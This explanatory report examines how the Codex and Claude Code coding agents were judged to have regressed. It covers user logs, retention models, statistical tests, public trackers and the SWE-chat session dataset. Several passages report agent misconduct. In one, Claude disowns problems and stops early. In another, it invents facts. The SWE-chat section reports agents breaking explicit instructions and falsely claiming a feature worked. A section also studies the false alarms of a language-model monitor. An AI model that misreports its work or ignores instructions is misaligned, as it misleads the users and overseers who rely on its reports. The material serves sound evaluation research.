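In the autumn of 2025, a growing number of users complained that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had got worse. The complaints clustered around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither OpenAI's own use of Codex nor its summary metrics for the whole product gave immediate evidence of a decline. The company investigated anyway and found several small problems but no large one. Its main difficulty was working out which of many possible causes had produced an effect.

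### Narrowing the search

A request to Codex starts in a program on the user's computer, passes through OpenAI's programming interface (API), and ends at a model running on one of several kinds of hardware, so the engineers had to search several stages.

The engineers first rebuilt Codex's feedback command so that users could label a conversation as a bug, a good result or a bad result and add a comment. OpenAI could now trace each report to the exact hardware that had run the model. Anthropic had lacked this kind of link between reports and hardware during the Claude serving faults two months earlier. OpenAI's engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

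Such reports need to be compared with traffic. If older hardware serves 20% of sessions but accounts for 40% of complaints, its complaint rate is about 2.7 times that of the rest. The total number of complaints is less informative, because OpenAI was encouraging people to use the command.

The company then moved all its staff to the setup that customers used. Until then, employees could have missed a fault because their requests took a different path.

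Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags and planned to remove another 80. A feature flag turns a piece of code on or off, often for only some users, so two users with the same version of Codex may be running different code. Removing flags makes later faults easier to trace. But if one of the removed flags had been causing a problem, removing them all together would have fixed it without showing which flag was responsible.

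Finally, a small team spent a week, from Monday to Friday, proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time.

| Suspect | What OpenAI did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ran evaluations on each type and modeled user retention | Older hardware did slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it |
| Summaries of long sessions | Ran evaluations with different numbers of summaries | Performance fell as summaries accumulated |
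| File edits | Read users' reports | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again |
| Slow tasks | Checked response times and read reported sessions | Response times had improved, but the model sometimes retried with longer and longer time limits |
| Changes of language | Examined how the servers choose tokens | A bug affected under 0.25% of sessions |
| Codex versions | Ran evaluations on every version from 0.40 on | No regression, and version 0.45 used about 10% fewer tokens |
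| Web search and prompts | Ran evaluations of web search and of two months of prompt changes | Neither contributed |
| The API | Reviewed over 100 code changes and compared the tokens sent to the model | Two extra line breaks, which OpenAI judged harmless |

The language bug was too rare to change an overall metric much. OpenAI sometimes restricts the model's next token to options that fit a required format. A mistake in this step pushed the model into unfamiliar token sequences, and it might then switch from English to Korean mid-answer.

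### Long sessions and more complicated setups

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, Codex has the model summarize the conversation, then replaces the conversation with the summary. OpenAI calls this compaction. In a long session, the model might summarize a conversation that already began with a summary, and any detail missing from the first summary could not be recovered. OpenAI changed the method to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that encourages users to keep conversations short.

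More frequent compaction could have lowered average quality without any change to the model or the software. Suppose Codex succeeds in 80% of sessions without compaction and 65% of those with it. If the share of sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 20%, the overall success rate falls from 78.5% to 77%. Tibo found that this share was rising but gave no figures for it.

Keeping the whole conversation can also reduce accuracy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a dialogue even when the tasks stayed equally difficult. The model's replies became more alike but remained coherent, so a monitor that checked only for a drop in coherence would have missed the failure.

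Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools through MCP, a standard for such connections. This change in case mix matters because OpenAI's evaluations favored simple setups. Turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, so an analyst who tracked only session length would have missed the change.

### What the retention model could show

OpenAI trained statistical models to predict hourly user retention, looking for patterns in real use. Tibo does not define this measure, but it presumably tracks whether people who used Codex in one hour came back in a later one. The predictors included the AI model, Codex version, operating system, time of day, cluster (group of servers), hardware and subscription plan. Retention was somewhat lower on older hardware.

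This could happen even if the hardware made no difference. For example, 50% of people with small jobs might return, compared with 70% of people with large projects. If people with small jobs made up 60% of users on old hardware and 40% on new hardware, retention would be 58% on the old and 62% on the new.

The predictors Tibo names do not include job size or task difficulty, so the statistical models could not correct for either. Correcting for the recorded predictors can also fail if they are too strongly correlated. If all the old chips are in one cluster, for example, the data cannot separate the effect of a slow chip from that of a slow network in the same building. Comparisons between software versions can also mislead, because users who update promptly may already be keener on Codex.

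In the evaluations on each type of hardware, OpenAI could give every type the same tasks. This removed the differences between users and provided better evidence that the old hardware itself was worse. But small differences between hardware types are normal even when nothing is broken. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips may add them in a different order, which can change the model's next word and then the rest of the answer. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), one existing remedy makes answers reproducible on a single type of chip but slows a central calculation by about 20%, and answers still differ between types.

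The effect is largest on tests with few problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much the accuracy of one small reasoning model on four GPUs varied across settings. The standard deviation was 8.4 percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, and 1.4 points on a set of 500 problems.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) describes a paired test for telling a real loss from this kind of noise. The test compares two systems on the same tasks and counts only the tasks whose result changes, where b is the number that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. If neither system is better, each change is equally likely to go either way, so b should follow a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of one half.

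Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, 25 succeed only on the new hardware and 20 only on the old. The old hardware scores one percentage point worse, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 28% of the time. With 5,000 tasks and a split of 250 to 200, that chance falls to about 1%. Testing ten types of hardware at that 1% threshold would give a roughly 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Kübler and colleagues could detect losses as small as 0.3% by combining many tasks, and they advise leaving out tasks whose results are unlikely to change.

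Tibo calls the hardware problems "slight" and gives no scores or task counts, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation. The agreement between the evaluations and the retention model makes a fault in the old hardware more likely, but it does not show that the fault caused many of the complaints. For example, if the old hardware handled 10% of sessions and solved one fewer task in every hundred, removing it would raise the overall success rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

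### A randomized comparison

OpenAI could have settled the question with an A/B test that randomly assigned users within one cluster to old or new hardware and kept them there for a week or more. Both groups would use the same model and the same mix of Codex versions, so a clear difference in retention would have to come from the hardware. If 60% of users normally return, detecting a fall to 59% with the usual 80% power would take

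n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 0.01² ≈ 38,000

users in each group. The company could have done this while retiring the old hardware, by moving a random half of its users first.

The same approach works for feature flags. If OpenAI turns each flag on or off independently at random, analysts can use data from every user to estimate the average effect of each flag. Finding harmful combinations of flags takes more users.

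Removing the old hardware immediately was still reasonable, since a delay would have left some users on servers that the engineers suspected. But OpenAI made several other changes around the same time, so if complaints had then fallen, it would have been hard to tell which change had caused the drop.

### Were the users wrong?

Tibo reported that the team found no "conclusive large issue" that would explain a consistent decline. Many users could still have been getting worse results. Several faults that each affect 1% of sessions can together affect several percent, and a user whose sessions have grown longer may get worse answers even if OpenAI has not degraded the model.

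The investigation also missed at least one serious fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces it to version 0.43, which OpenAI released on October 1, 2025. A new security measure deleted settings that other programs use to find their software libraries. Scientific computing programs that Codex launched might then use a slow library or run on the CPU instead of the GPU. In one of the developer's tests, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7 seconds. The deletion happened before most of Codex's logging had started, so it left little trace.

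The developer reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI acknowledged slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanked the developer. According to the note on the fix, engineers had added the measure as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem.

OpenAI's October evaluations covered versions from before and after this fault. They probably missed it because the test tasks did not use the affected libraries, or because a slow answer still counted as correct. The fault cannot explain the first complaints, which came before October 1, and it affected only people with certain setups. But it does show that testing every version can still miss a fault.

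The model itself may also have changed. In a September 23 note in *Codex가 업그레이드되었습니다* (2025), the Korean edition of the launch announcement, OpenAI told developers that it would regularly update the model behind the name GPT-5-Codex. Tibo describes tests of Codex versions, hardware and prompts, but no comparison of successive versions of the model.

Users very often complain that models have got worse. Threads such as *GPT-5.4 in Codex Feels Degraded* and *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* appeared on OpenAI's forum after later releases. Suppose a real regression occurs in one month out of ten, and such threads appear in 90% of months with a regression and 60% of months without one. Seeing a thread then raises the probability of a regression only from 10% to 14%.

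Specific complaints are much stronger evidence. If reports of Korean text in English answers appear in half of the months with a regression but only 1% of the others, seeing them raises the probability of a regression from 10% to about 85%. Some users can check their suspicions themselves. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes a user who sensed a sudden change in February 2026, looked in the logs, and found GPT-5.2 answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex.

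### A language model as the monitor

OpenAI used Codex to help with the investigation, including the data analysis. A company might also have a language model monitor its service every day. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested a simple version of this idea and got many false alarms.

The researchers used a simulated online service in which a program adds and removes servers as traffic changes. AI agents had written the programs in advance. The researchers then altered the service, for example by making new servers take fifteen minutes to start instead of three. Each run lasted ten days, and the change took effect after the third day.

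GLM-5.2, a language model that had written none of the programs, received hourly summaries of ten normal days and of the run so far. After each day the researchers asked it whether the service had changed. The first time it answered "changed", the agent that had written the program was called in to repair it. Each run allowed only one such call, so a false alarm used up the only chance of repair.

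The researchers had predicted that GLM-5.2 would raise the alarm too early in at most 10% of runs. It did so in 57% of the 46 runs where a program written by Codex later failed, and in 71%, 100% and 100% of the corresponding runs for programs by three other models. If the risk was equal and independent on each of the three normal days, a rate of 57% would mean a false alarm on about one normal day in four.

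For the Codex programs, a simple statistical monitor raised no false alarms on unchanged days. It estimated the normal range of each measurement from 20 earlier runs of each program, and flagged the program for repair when a measurement left that range. The programs achieved 83% of their normal success over the ten days with this monitor, compared with 55% with GLM-5.2.

The statistical monitor had a different weakness, which was that it raised false alarms in 51% of the cases where the service changed but the program kept working. For Codex, a shift toward more complicated setups could trigger the same kind of alarm without any fault in the product. A simpler rule, which called for repair when a day's success fell below half that of the preceding days, did about as well overall. But that rule requires a record of whether each task succeeded, which a coding product often lacks.

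GLM-5.2 answered without extended reasoning, and better methods may avoid its mistakes. In another of the paper's tests, Codex could use its tools up to 60 times to analyze full records of its programs playing a video game. It identified all 120 episodes in which a change had made the program fail, and raised no false alarms on 80 unchanged ones.

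## Claude Code in spring 2026, measured from a user's own logs

In the 2025 investigations, Anthropic and OpenAI had the usage data, while their customers had little more than impressions. In spring 2026 a customer had data too, because Claude Code stores a record of each session on the user's computer. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of such records and called the product "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Three weeks later Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, but the causes it gave only partly match the logs.

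### What the logs recorded

Laurenzo filed the complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The logs belonged to Ben Vanik, a collaborator on the same compiler project, who posted the full text under the username benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The logs covered 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1 and 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions by the agent, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test.

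| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to 23 | Mar 24 to Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| Visible changes of mind ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

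An agent that edits a file without reading it is partly guessing. For example, Vanik found new code inserted between a function and the comment describing it.

Interruptions rose from about one in 1,100 tool calls to one in 88. The baseline rests on only about 15 interruptions, since the published percentages imply some 16,000 tool calls in the first two weeks, but the rise is still far too large to be chance. Its cause is harder to identify, because a user who has lost faith in an agent watches it more closely and stops it sooner. In Vanik's prompts, "great" and "please" also became about half as common.

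Vanik also wrote a script that ran whenever Claude was about to end its turn. It searched Claude's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point", and for excuses such as "not caused by my" changes. If it found one, it blocked the stop and prompted Claude to keep working. Vanik reports that the script blocked no stops before March 8 and 173 in the 17 days after, about ten a day.

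The jump from zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Vanik added each phrase after an incident in which Claude had used it, and describes the script as unnecessary in the good period, so it may not have been running then. A fair comparison would search the messages from both periods for the finished list of phrases, but it is unclear whether the zero comes from such a search. The behavior was not entirely new either, since Vanik counted six occasions before March 8 when a user had to correct Claude for disowning a problem, and 13 afterwards.

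### Anthropic's first reply

Claude can reason in text before it acts, and more reasoning usually gives better results. The analysis attributed the regression to a cut in this reasoning, which Anthropic had supposedly hidden by removing the text from users' logs.

Vanik estimated the length of each block of reasoning from the coded signature attached to it. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month. The reasoning then disappeared completely from the logs between March 5 and 12. Users had reported a decline on March 8, the day the share of reasoning that was hidden passed half.

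Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on April 6. According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026), he said that only the display had changed. Claude was still reasoning on Anthropic's servers, he said, so anyone analyzing locally stored logs would find the reasoning missing and could draw the wrong conclusion. He pointed instead to two changes. On February 9, Opus 4.6 had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons at each turn. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort, a setting that controls how much Claude reasons, from high to medium.

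Cherny's correction weakens the link with March 8, but it does not explain the February decline, when all the reasoning was still visible. The signatures also fit poorly with lower effort as the main cause, because the estimated median did not fall when the default effort did. It was about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 after March 12. Perhaps Vanik's sessions did not use the default. Laurenzo replied that no combination of effort settings had changed the behavior the script was detecting.

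Cherny then examined five transcripts from a user who was already running Claude at high effort. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's running commentary on the affair, quotes the finding that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for the payment service Stripe. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. This pointed to a fault in adaptive thinking that a higher effort setting would not fix.

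A bug that made Claude forget its own reasoning had been live since March 26, but when a commenter later asked whether Cherny knew of any internal change that could explain the decline, Cherny said there was none.

### Three causes and why the checks missed them

On April 23 Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness.

The first was the lower default effort, in force from March 4 to April 7. Anthropic's evaluations had detected slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company thought that a good trade. Users disagreed, but most stayed on medium, even though Anthropic had explained the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to see. An analyst looking only at the settings people chose could have mistaken this for satisfaction. Complaints persuaded the company to reverse the decision.

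The second cause was the bug, which lasted from March 26 to April 10. Anthropic's servers keep recently processed text in a cache. After an hour of inactivity, that text is usually gone, and the servers must process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to shorten such conversations by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the bug made Claude Code keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session.

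Suppose a programmer asks Claude to fix a slow database query, then goes to lunch for 70 minutes. When the programmer returns, Claude can still see which files it changed, but with each new turn it loses the reasons for its previous steps. It may then repeat a search or undo a deliberate choice. Deleting this reasoning also stopped the servers from reusing cached text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

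The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an evaluation that runs each task straight through would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers failed to reproduce it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to confirm the cause. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code to review, along with the related code they needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

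The third cause was two sentences in Claude Code's standing instructions, in force from April 16 to 20. They limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested this limit for several weeks and found no regression. During the investigation, its engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed the 3% drop.

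Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or the margin of error, so the drop could be due to chance. But the same evaluation showed a drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely.

The company promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to these instructions, and to gradually release any changes that might reduce intelligence. It will also have more of its staff use the exact version customers get, as OpenAI did during the Codex investigation.

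The complaints had begun in early March, but at first Anthropic could not tell them from the normal variation in feedback. It credits the diagnosis to people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. As with the 2025 faults, it mentions no rise in interruptions or retries across its users. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". Fortune (2026) reported that some users were still angry and felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier response.

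### The dates side by side

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | Logs begin January 30 |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking, February 9 |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort, March 4; reasoning starts to disappear from logs, March 5 |
| March 9 | 2.2 | All reasoning hidden by March 12 |
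| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug in resumed sessions, March 26 |
| March 30 | 1.6 | Logs end April 1; Laurenzo publishes, April 2 |
| April 6 | no data | High effort restored, April 7; bug fixed, April 10 |
| April 13 | no data | Length limit added, April 16 |
| April 20 | no data | Length limit removed, April 20; Anthropic's account, April 23 |

About three-quarters of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 reads per edit had happened by the end of February, before any of the three causes Anthropic gave existed. The lower default effort could have contributed to the decline in March. The bug could have affected only the last week of the logs. The length limit came two weeks after Laurenzo published, so it cannot have affected the logs.

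Interruptions roughly doubled between the third period and the last, and the bug may have contributed. But the bug did not appear in most command-line sessions, and Vanik may have been using the command line. Growing impatience would explain the increase equally well.

The logs came before Anthropic's explanation and showed a large change in how Claude worked for this user, but they did not clearly detect the three causes Anthropic identified. Most of the change began before those causes, and Anthropic's account, which covers complaints from March onward, does not explain it.

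Adaptive thinking is the obvious candidate for the cause of the February decline. It arrived on February 9, the ratio fell the following week, and Cherny had seen turns with no reasoning. Anthropic left it out of the April account without saying why. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the bug that deleted reasoning may have caused those turns, or that the theory did not hold up under further investigation. The bug could explain transcripts from early April, but not a decline in February.

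The change of model is another possible cause. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so its predecessor, Opus 4.5, probably did some of the work in Vanik's baseline. A new model can behave quite differently without being faulty. *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026) compared the two models across 2,837 of one user's tasks and found that Opus 4.6 made 44% more tool calls per task.

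### The limits of one user's data

Reads per edit depend heavily on the kind of work. Suppose that changing old code takes 11 reads per edit and writing new code takes two. If half of the edits are to old code, the overall ratio is 6.5. If only a tenth are, the ratio is 2.9, even though the agent reads as much as before for each kind of edit.

In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at once, on two parts of the compiler. In early March Vanik increased this to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. Agents now often sent helper agents to do research, so an agent might edit a file that a helper had already read. This could explain part of the decline in March, but the ratio had already fallen by mid-February, before the expansion. However, the steepest fall in the series, from 21.8 to 6.3, came in the first days of February, in what Vanik calls the good period. Because the ratio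 can drop by 70% while the user is still happy, it is a poor guide to quality without more information about the tasks. Vanik's January logs might have shown what was normal, but Claude had deleted them.

Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, analyzed the logs and wrote the report, which ends with the request "give me back my ability to think". A script's count of file reads doesn't depend on who writes it up, but several of the report's other figures do not hold together:

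- The 173 alerts from the stop script add up to 149 when sorted by category and 176 when sorted by day.
- The report says that requests to Claude rose 80-fold from February to March, and their estimated cost from $345 to $42,121. But it lists 5,608 user prompts for February and only 1,498 requests. Each prompt normally needs at least one request, so most of the February requests are almost certainly missing.
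- After March 8 the median length of reasoning supposedly varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day, compared with 2.6-fold before, which the report takes as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. The highest figure comes from an hour with 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with only 50, the range is again about 2.6-fold.

News outlets and blogs widely repeated the cost figures. *Thinking Depth Regression* also repeats the 8.8-fold range as evidence that reasoning depended on server load.

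The report makes dozens of comparisons and does not correct for their number. Christie ran 529 tests, of which about 26 would appear significant at the 5% level by chance, and only 21 remained significant after a strict correction. Christie also used scripts to insert most of the numbers into the text, which prevents some of the kinds of errors found in the Vanik report.

Vanik was well placed to run an experiment. Claude Code has a setting that turns off adaptive thinking, and a script could have applied it to a random half of new sessions. If this lowered the share of edits to unread files from 33.7% to 24.2%, detecting the drop with 80% power would require about 350 independent edits per group. With 20 edits per session and a correlation of 0.3 within sessions, each group would need about 120 sessions. Vanik's logs contain more than 100 session files a day, so a few days might have been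 enough. The result would have applied only to Vanik's work, but it would have separated the effect of adaptive thinking from that of the changing mix of tasks.

User-held logs are more reliable when they record the disputed quantity directly. In a separate complaint, Sean Swanson examined 119,866 requests to see how long Anthropic's servers kept cached text. Until March 5, they always kept it for one hour. From March 8 on, they kept between 83% and 93% of newly cached text for five minutes. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed a deliberate change on March 6 but denied that it was a regression. Swanson had dated the change correctly from outside the company, without a proxy. *Thinking Depth Regression* later attributed this finding to the bug in resumed sessions, but that bug arrived almost three weeks after the change in Swanson's logs.

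### Public trackers

Outsiders can also run their own evaluations. On April 12 BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. As VentureBeat reports, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks included in both tests, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from a single answer.

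A company called MarginLab runs a more careful version of this test each day, using 50 programming tasks from a benchmark called SWE-Bench-Pro. It runs them in Claude Code itself, so a fault in the harness can affect the score. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the score has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant for a single day, 4.8 points for a week (350 runs), and 2.3 points for four weeks.

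In StanAngeloff's Hacker News thread, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, a commenter noted on April 6 that this tracker was "reporting Nominal". That is evidence against a collapse in Claude's ability to solve ordinary programming tasks, but not against a small decline. According to *Claude Regressions*, a less reliable summary page, MarginLab's average has fallen two points since March, from 57% to 55%, which is still below the four-week threshold. The length limit lasted only four days, or about 200 runs. The threshold for that many runs would be six or seven points, so the tracker had little chance of detecting a 3% drop.

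Daily trackers can detect larger changes. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes another daily tracker, which uses SWE-Bench-Pro. Claude Code solved about 54% of tasks with Opus 4.6 and about 65% with Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 score stayed near 65% for its first month, which included the four days of the length limit, and later fell to about 52%, a drop Brown calls significant. Brown sells access to competing models, so he has a commercial interest in showing that any one model can decline.

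Even a much larger tracker would have missed the bug in resumed sessions if it ran every task without a break. To catch it, the tracker would have had to leave some tasks idle for more than an hour and then resume them.

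## What the SWE-chat sessions show about interruptions, pushback and discarded code

Interruptions rose more than tenfold in Vanik's logs, but one person's logs cannot show whether people in general interrupt an agent because its work is bad. Answering that requires sessions from many users, which AI companies rarely publish. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public collection of sessions from developers who had chosen to record their work. Outsiders can use it to check how well three signals track quality: interruptions, pushback (the user's objections after the agent has finished a turn) and the share of the agent's code that users keep.

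The developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves a transcript of each session with a coding agent and links it to a commit, a version of the code that the developer decides to save. If the project is public on GitHub, anyone can download both. The first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, held about 6,000 sessions from 205 repositories (project folders). The September release held more than three times as many, from 707 repositories and 589 people. About 16% of its sessions come from Entire's own repository. The developers are early adopters who work on public code, and their habits may differ from those of programmers at a bank.

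### Tracing a line of code

To find out which of the agent's lines survive, a program replays every edit the agent made, in order, and tags each line as either old or written by the agent. It then compares the result with the commit. Baumann and colleagues compute two rates:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival = agent lines in the commit / agent lines present when the agent finished

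Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. It has written 120 lines, and 100 remain. If the user commits 60, coding efficiency is 50% (60 of the 120 lines written) and code survival is 60% (60 of the 100 that remain). In the September release, coding efficiency was 59.4% and code survival was 65.4%.

The tracing seems accurate. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 of the deleted passages were completely gone, four reappeared with small changes, and four resembled something in the commit. But the method does not record why a line disappeared. The user may have removed a bug, or a temporary script that was no longer needed.

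Code can also survive because nobody looked at it closely. Users kept more of the agent's code in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent writes at least 99% of the committed code. In the April release, coding efficiency was 59.0% in these sessions and 38.2% in sessions where the user wrote some of the code too. Yet in the September release, vibe-coded commits also had the highest rate of possible security flaws, at 0.47 per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for joint work and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. An automatic scanner counted these flaws, and two of its many rules produced nearly half of them, so the gap may partly reflect the types of file involved.

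Missing sessions are a bigger obstacle to detecting regressions. If a user throws away everything the agent wrote, there is no commit, so the session never enters SWE-chat. Suppose 100 sessions have an average coding efficiency of 60%, and ten of them are hard tasks that average 40%. If a bad update leads users to discard all the code from those ten, the remaining 90 sessions average 62.2%, and measured efficiency rises even though the product has got worse. A company that records every session can avoid this error by counting abandoned sessions as 0% efficient.

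### What counts as pushback

Baumann and colleagues sort each user message into one of four categories. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or a new direction ("you changed the wrong file"). In a rejection, the user refuses the work without saying what to do instead ("undo that"). In a failure report, the user describes something broken ("I get a 404 now"). The fourth category is for all other messages, which don't count as pushback. Two people independently labeled the same 90 messages and agreed on 80.

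A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, labeled the full dataset. It matched 67% of 100 labels that the two people had settled together, or 79% when it only had to tell pushback from other messages. If the model mislabels 21% of pushback messages and 21% of other messages, a true rise of one percentage point in pushback over time appears as a rise of only 0.58 points, and an analyst needs about three times as many messages to detect it.

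In the September data, Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts and interrupted in another 4.5% of turns. Pushback doesn't always mean the agent failed, because corrections are defined to include changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". Pushback also depends heavily on the task. It reached 74% for work on the visual part of websites and apps, where people often have to see a result before they know what they want. If the share of prompts for such work grew by five percentage points, overall pushback would rise by about 1.5 points even if the agent stayed the same.

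Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, applied a stricter test to 20,574 sessions, which included the April release of SWE-chat. They had GPT-5.4 list episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass removed 46% of these episodes. In some, the developer had never expressed dissatisfaction, and in others the log lacked the evidence to blame the agent. About five episodes per 100 turns remained for command-line agents, the kind recorded in SWE-chat.

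Baumann and colleagues found pushback in about 40% of turns in their April data. Some of the eightfold difference arises because one episode can contain several objections, but much of what the simpler method counts as pushback is probably ordinary steering. The stricter method, however, misses small bugs that developers fix by hand without comment.

### A rise of 15 points

Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4% between the April and September releases. Developers released several new models in those months, so better agents are an obvious explanation, but the sessions also came from different projects, people and agents. Claude Code's share fell from 85% to 68.8%, and at least 500 repositories were new.

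The shift away from Claude Code cannot explain the 15.1-point rise by itself, provided that sessions with different agents carry similar weight in the average. If Claude Code and the other agents each kept a constant efficiency and only their shares of the data changed, the other agents would have to be 93 points more efficient than Claude Code to produce that rise, which would put them above 100%.

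Vibe coding also grew from under 20% of sessions in February to more than 50% by late summer, which could explain much of the rise, but not quite all of it. At April's rates, a dataset of only vibe coding would have scored 59.0%.

The new repositories could explain all of it. If April's sessions make up a third of the September release and still average 44.3%, the newer sessions must average about 67%. Agents may find it much easier to write code that people keep in a small new project than in a large old one. Here is an invented example in which the agents improve by two points on each kind of project:

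| Kind of project | Share of agents' code, April | Efficiency, April | Share of agents' code, September | Efficiency, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and old | 75% | 35% | 35% | 37% |
| Small and new | 25% | 70% | 65% | 72% |
| All | 100% | 43.75% | 100% | 59.75% |

The overall figure rises by 16 points. To remove the effect of the changing mix, an analyst applies April's shares to September's efficiencies:

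0.75 × 37% + 0.25 × 72% = 45.75%.

The reweighted rise is two points, which is how much the agents improved.

For SWE-chat, each group would be a pair of one agent and one repository. Repositories that first appeared after April have no April share, so the analyst would have to drop them and compare earlier and later sessions within each pair from the original 205 repositories. Many pairs would contain few sessions, especially since the researchers could match only 47.7% of sessions to a commit clearly enough to calculate efficiency. The projects would also be several months older, and their owners might check the code less carefully. Still, if efficiency rose by ten points or more within most of these pairs, better agents would become a much more likely explanation. The dataset is public, so anyone could run this test.

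Pushback and interruptions both stayed fairly stable from January to September, which gives little sign of a large improvement. Users may have moved on to harder tasks as the agents improved, or the efficiency figure may overstate how much the agents improved.

Tang and colleagues separated one source of case mix in their data. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell, but a growing share of episodes involved the agent breaking an explicit instruction or misreporting its work, for example by claiming that a feature worked when it did not. This looks like a regression in conduct alongside an improvement in ability.

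However, later sessions came more often from command-line agents, where broken instructions and misreporting both make up a larger share of episodes than in code editors. When the researchers estimated the trends separately for the two settings, the share of broken instructions still rose significantly in each. The share of misreporting also rose in each, but neither rise was statistically significant, so the evidence for that trend is much weaker.

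A type of problem can also make up a growing share of all problems while becoming less frequent. If coding errors fall from ten to four per 100 turns and broken instructions fall from five to four, broken instructions go from a third of the problems to half.

A change in the mix of sessions may also account for some of the overall decline. Editor sessions had about 13 episodes per 100 turns and command-line sessions about five, so a shift toward command-line sessions lowers the combined rate even if neither kind of agent improves.

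### Why experienced users interrupt more

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent almost twice as often as new users, but they also let it work without asking permission more often. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval, which lets it edit files and run commands without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

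Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. Suppose Claude is about to delete the wrong folder. A new user sees a permission request and refuses it. An experienced user, who has turned those requests off, sees the command start and presses the interrupt key. Claude makes the same mistake both times, but only the experienced user interrupts it.

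The change in settings probably doesn't fully explain the rise in interruptions. For it alone to raise the rate from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in.

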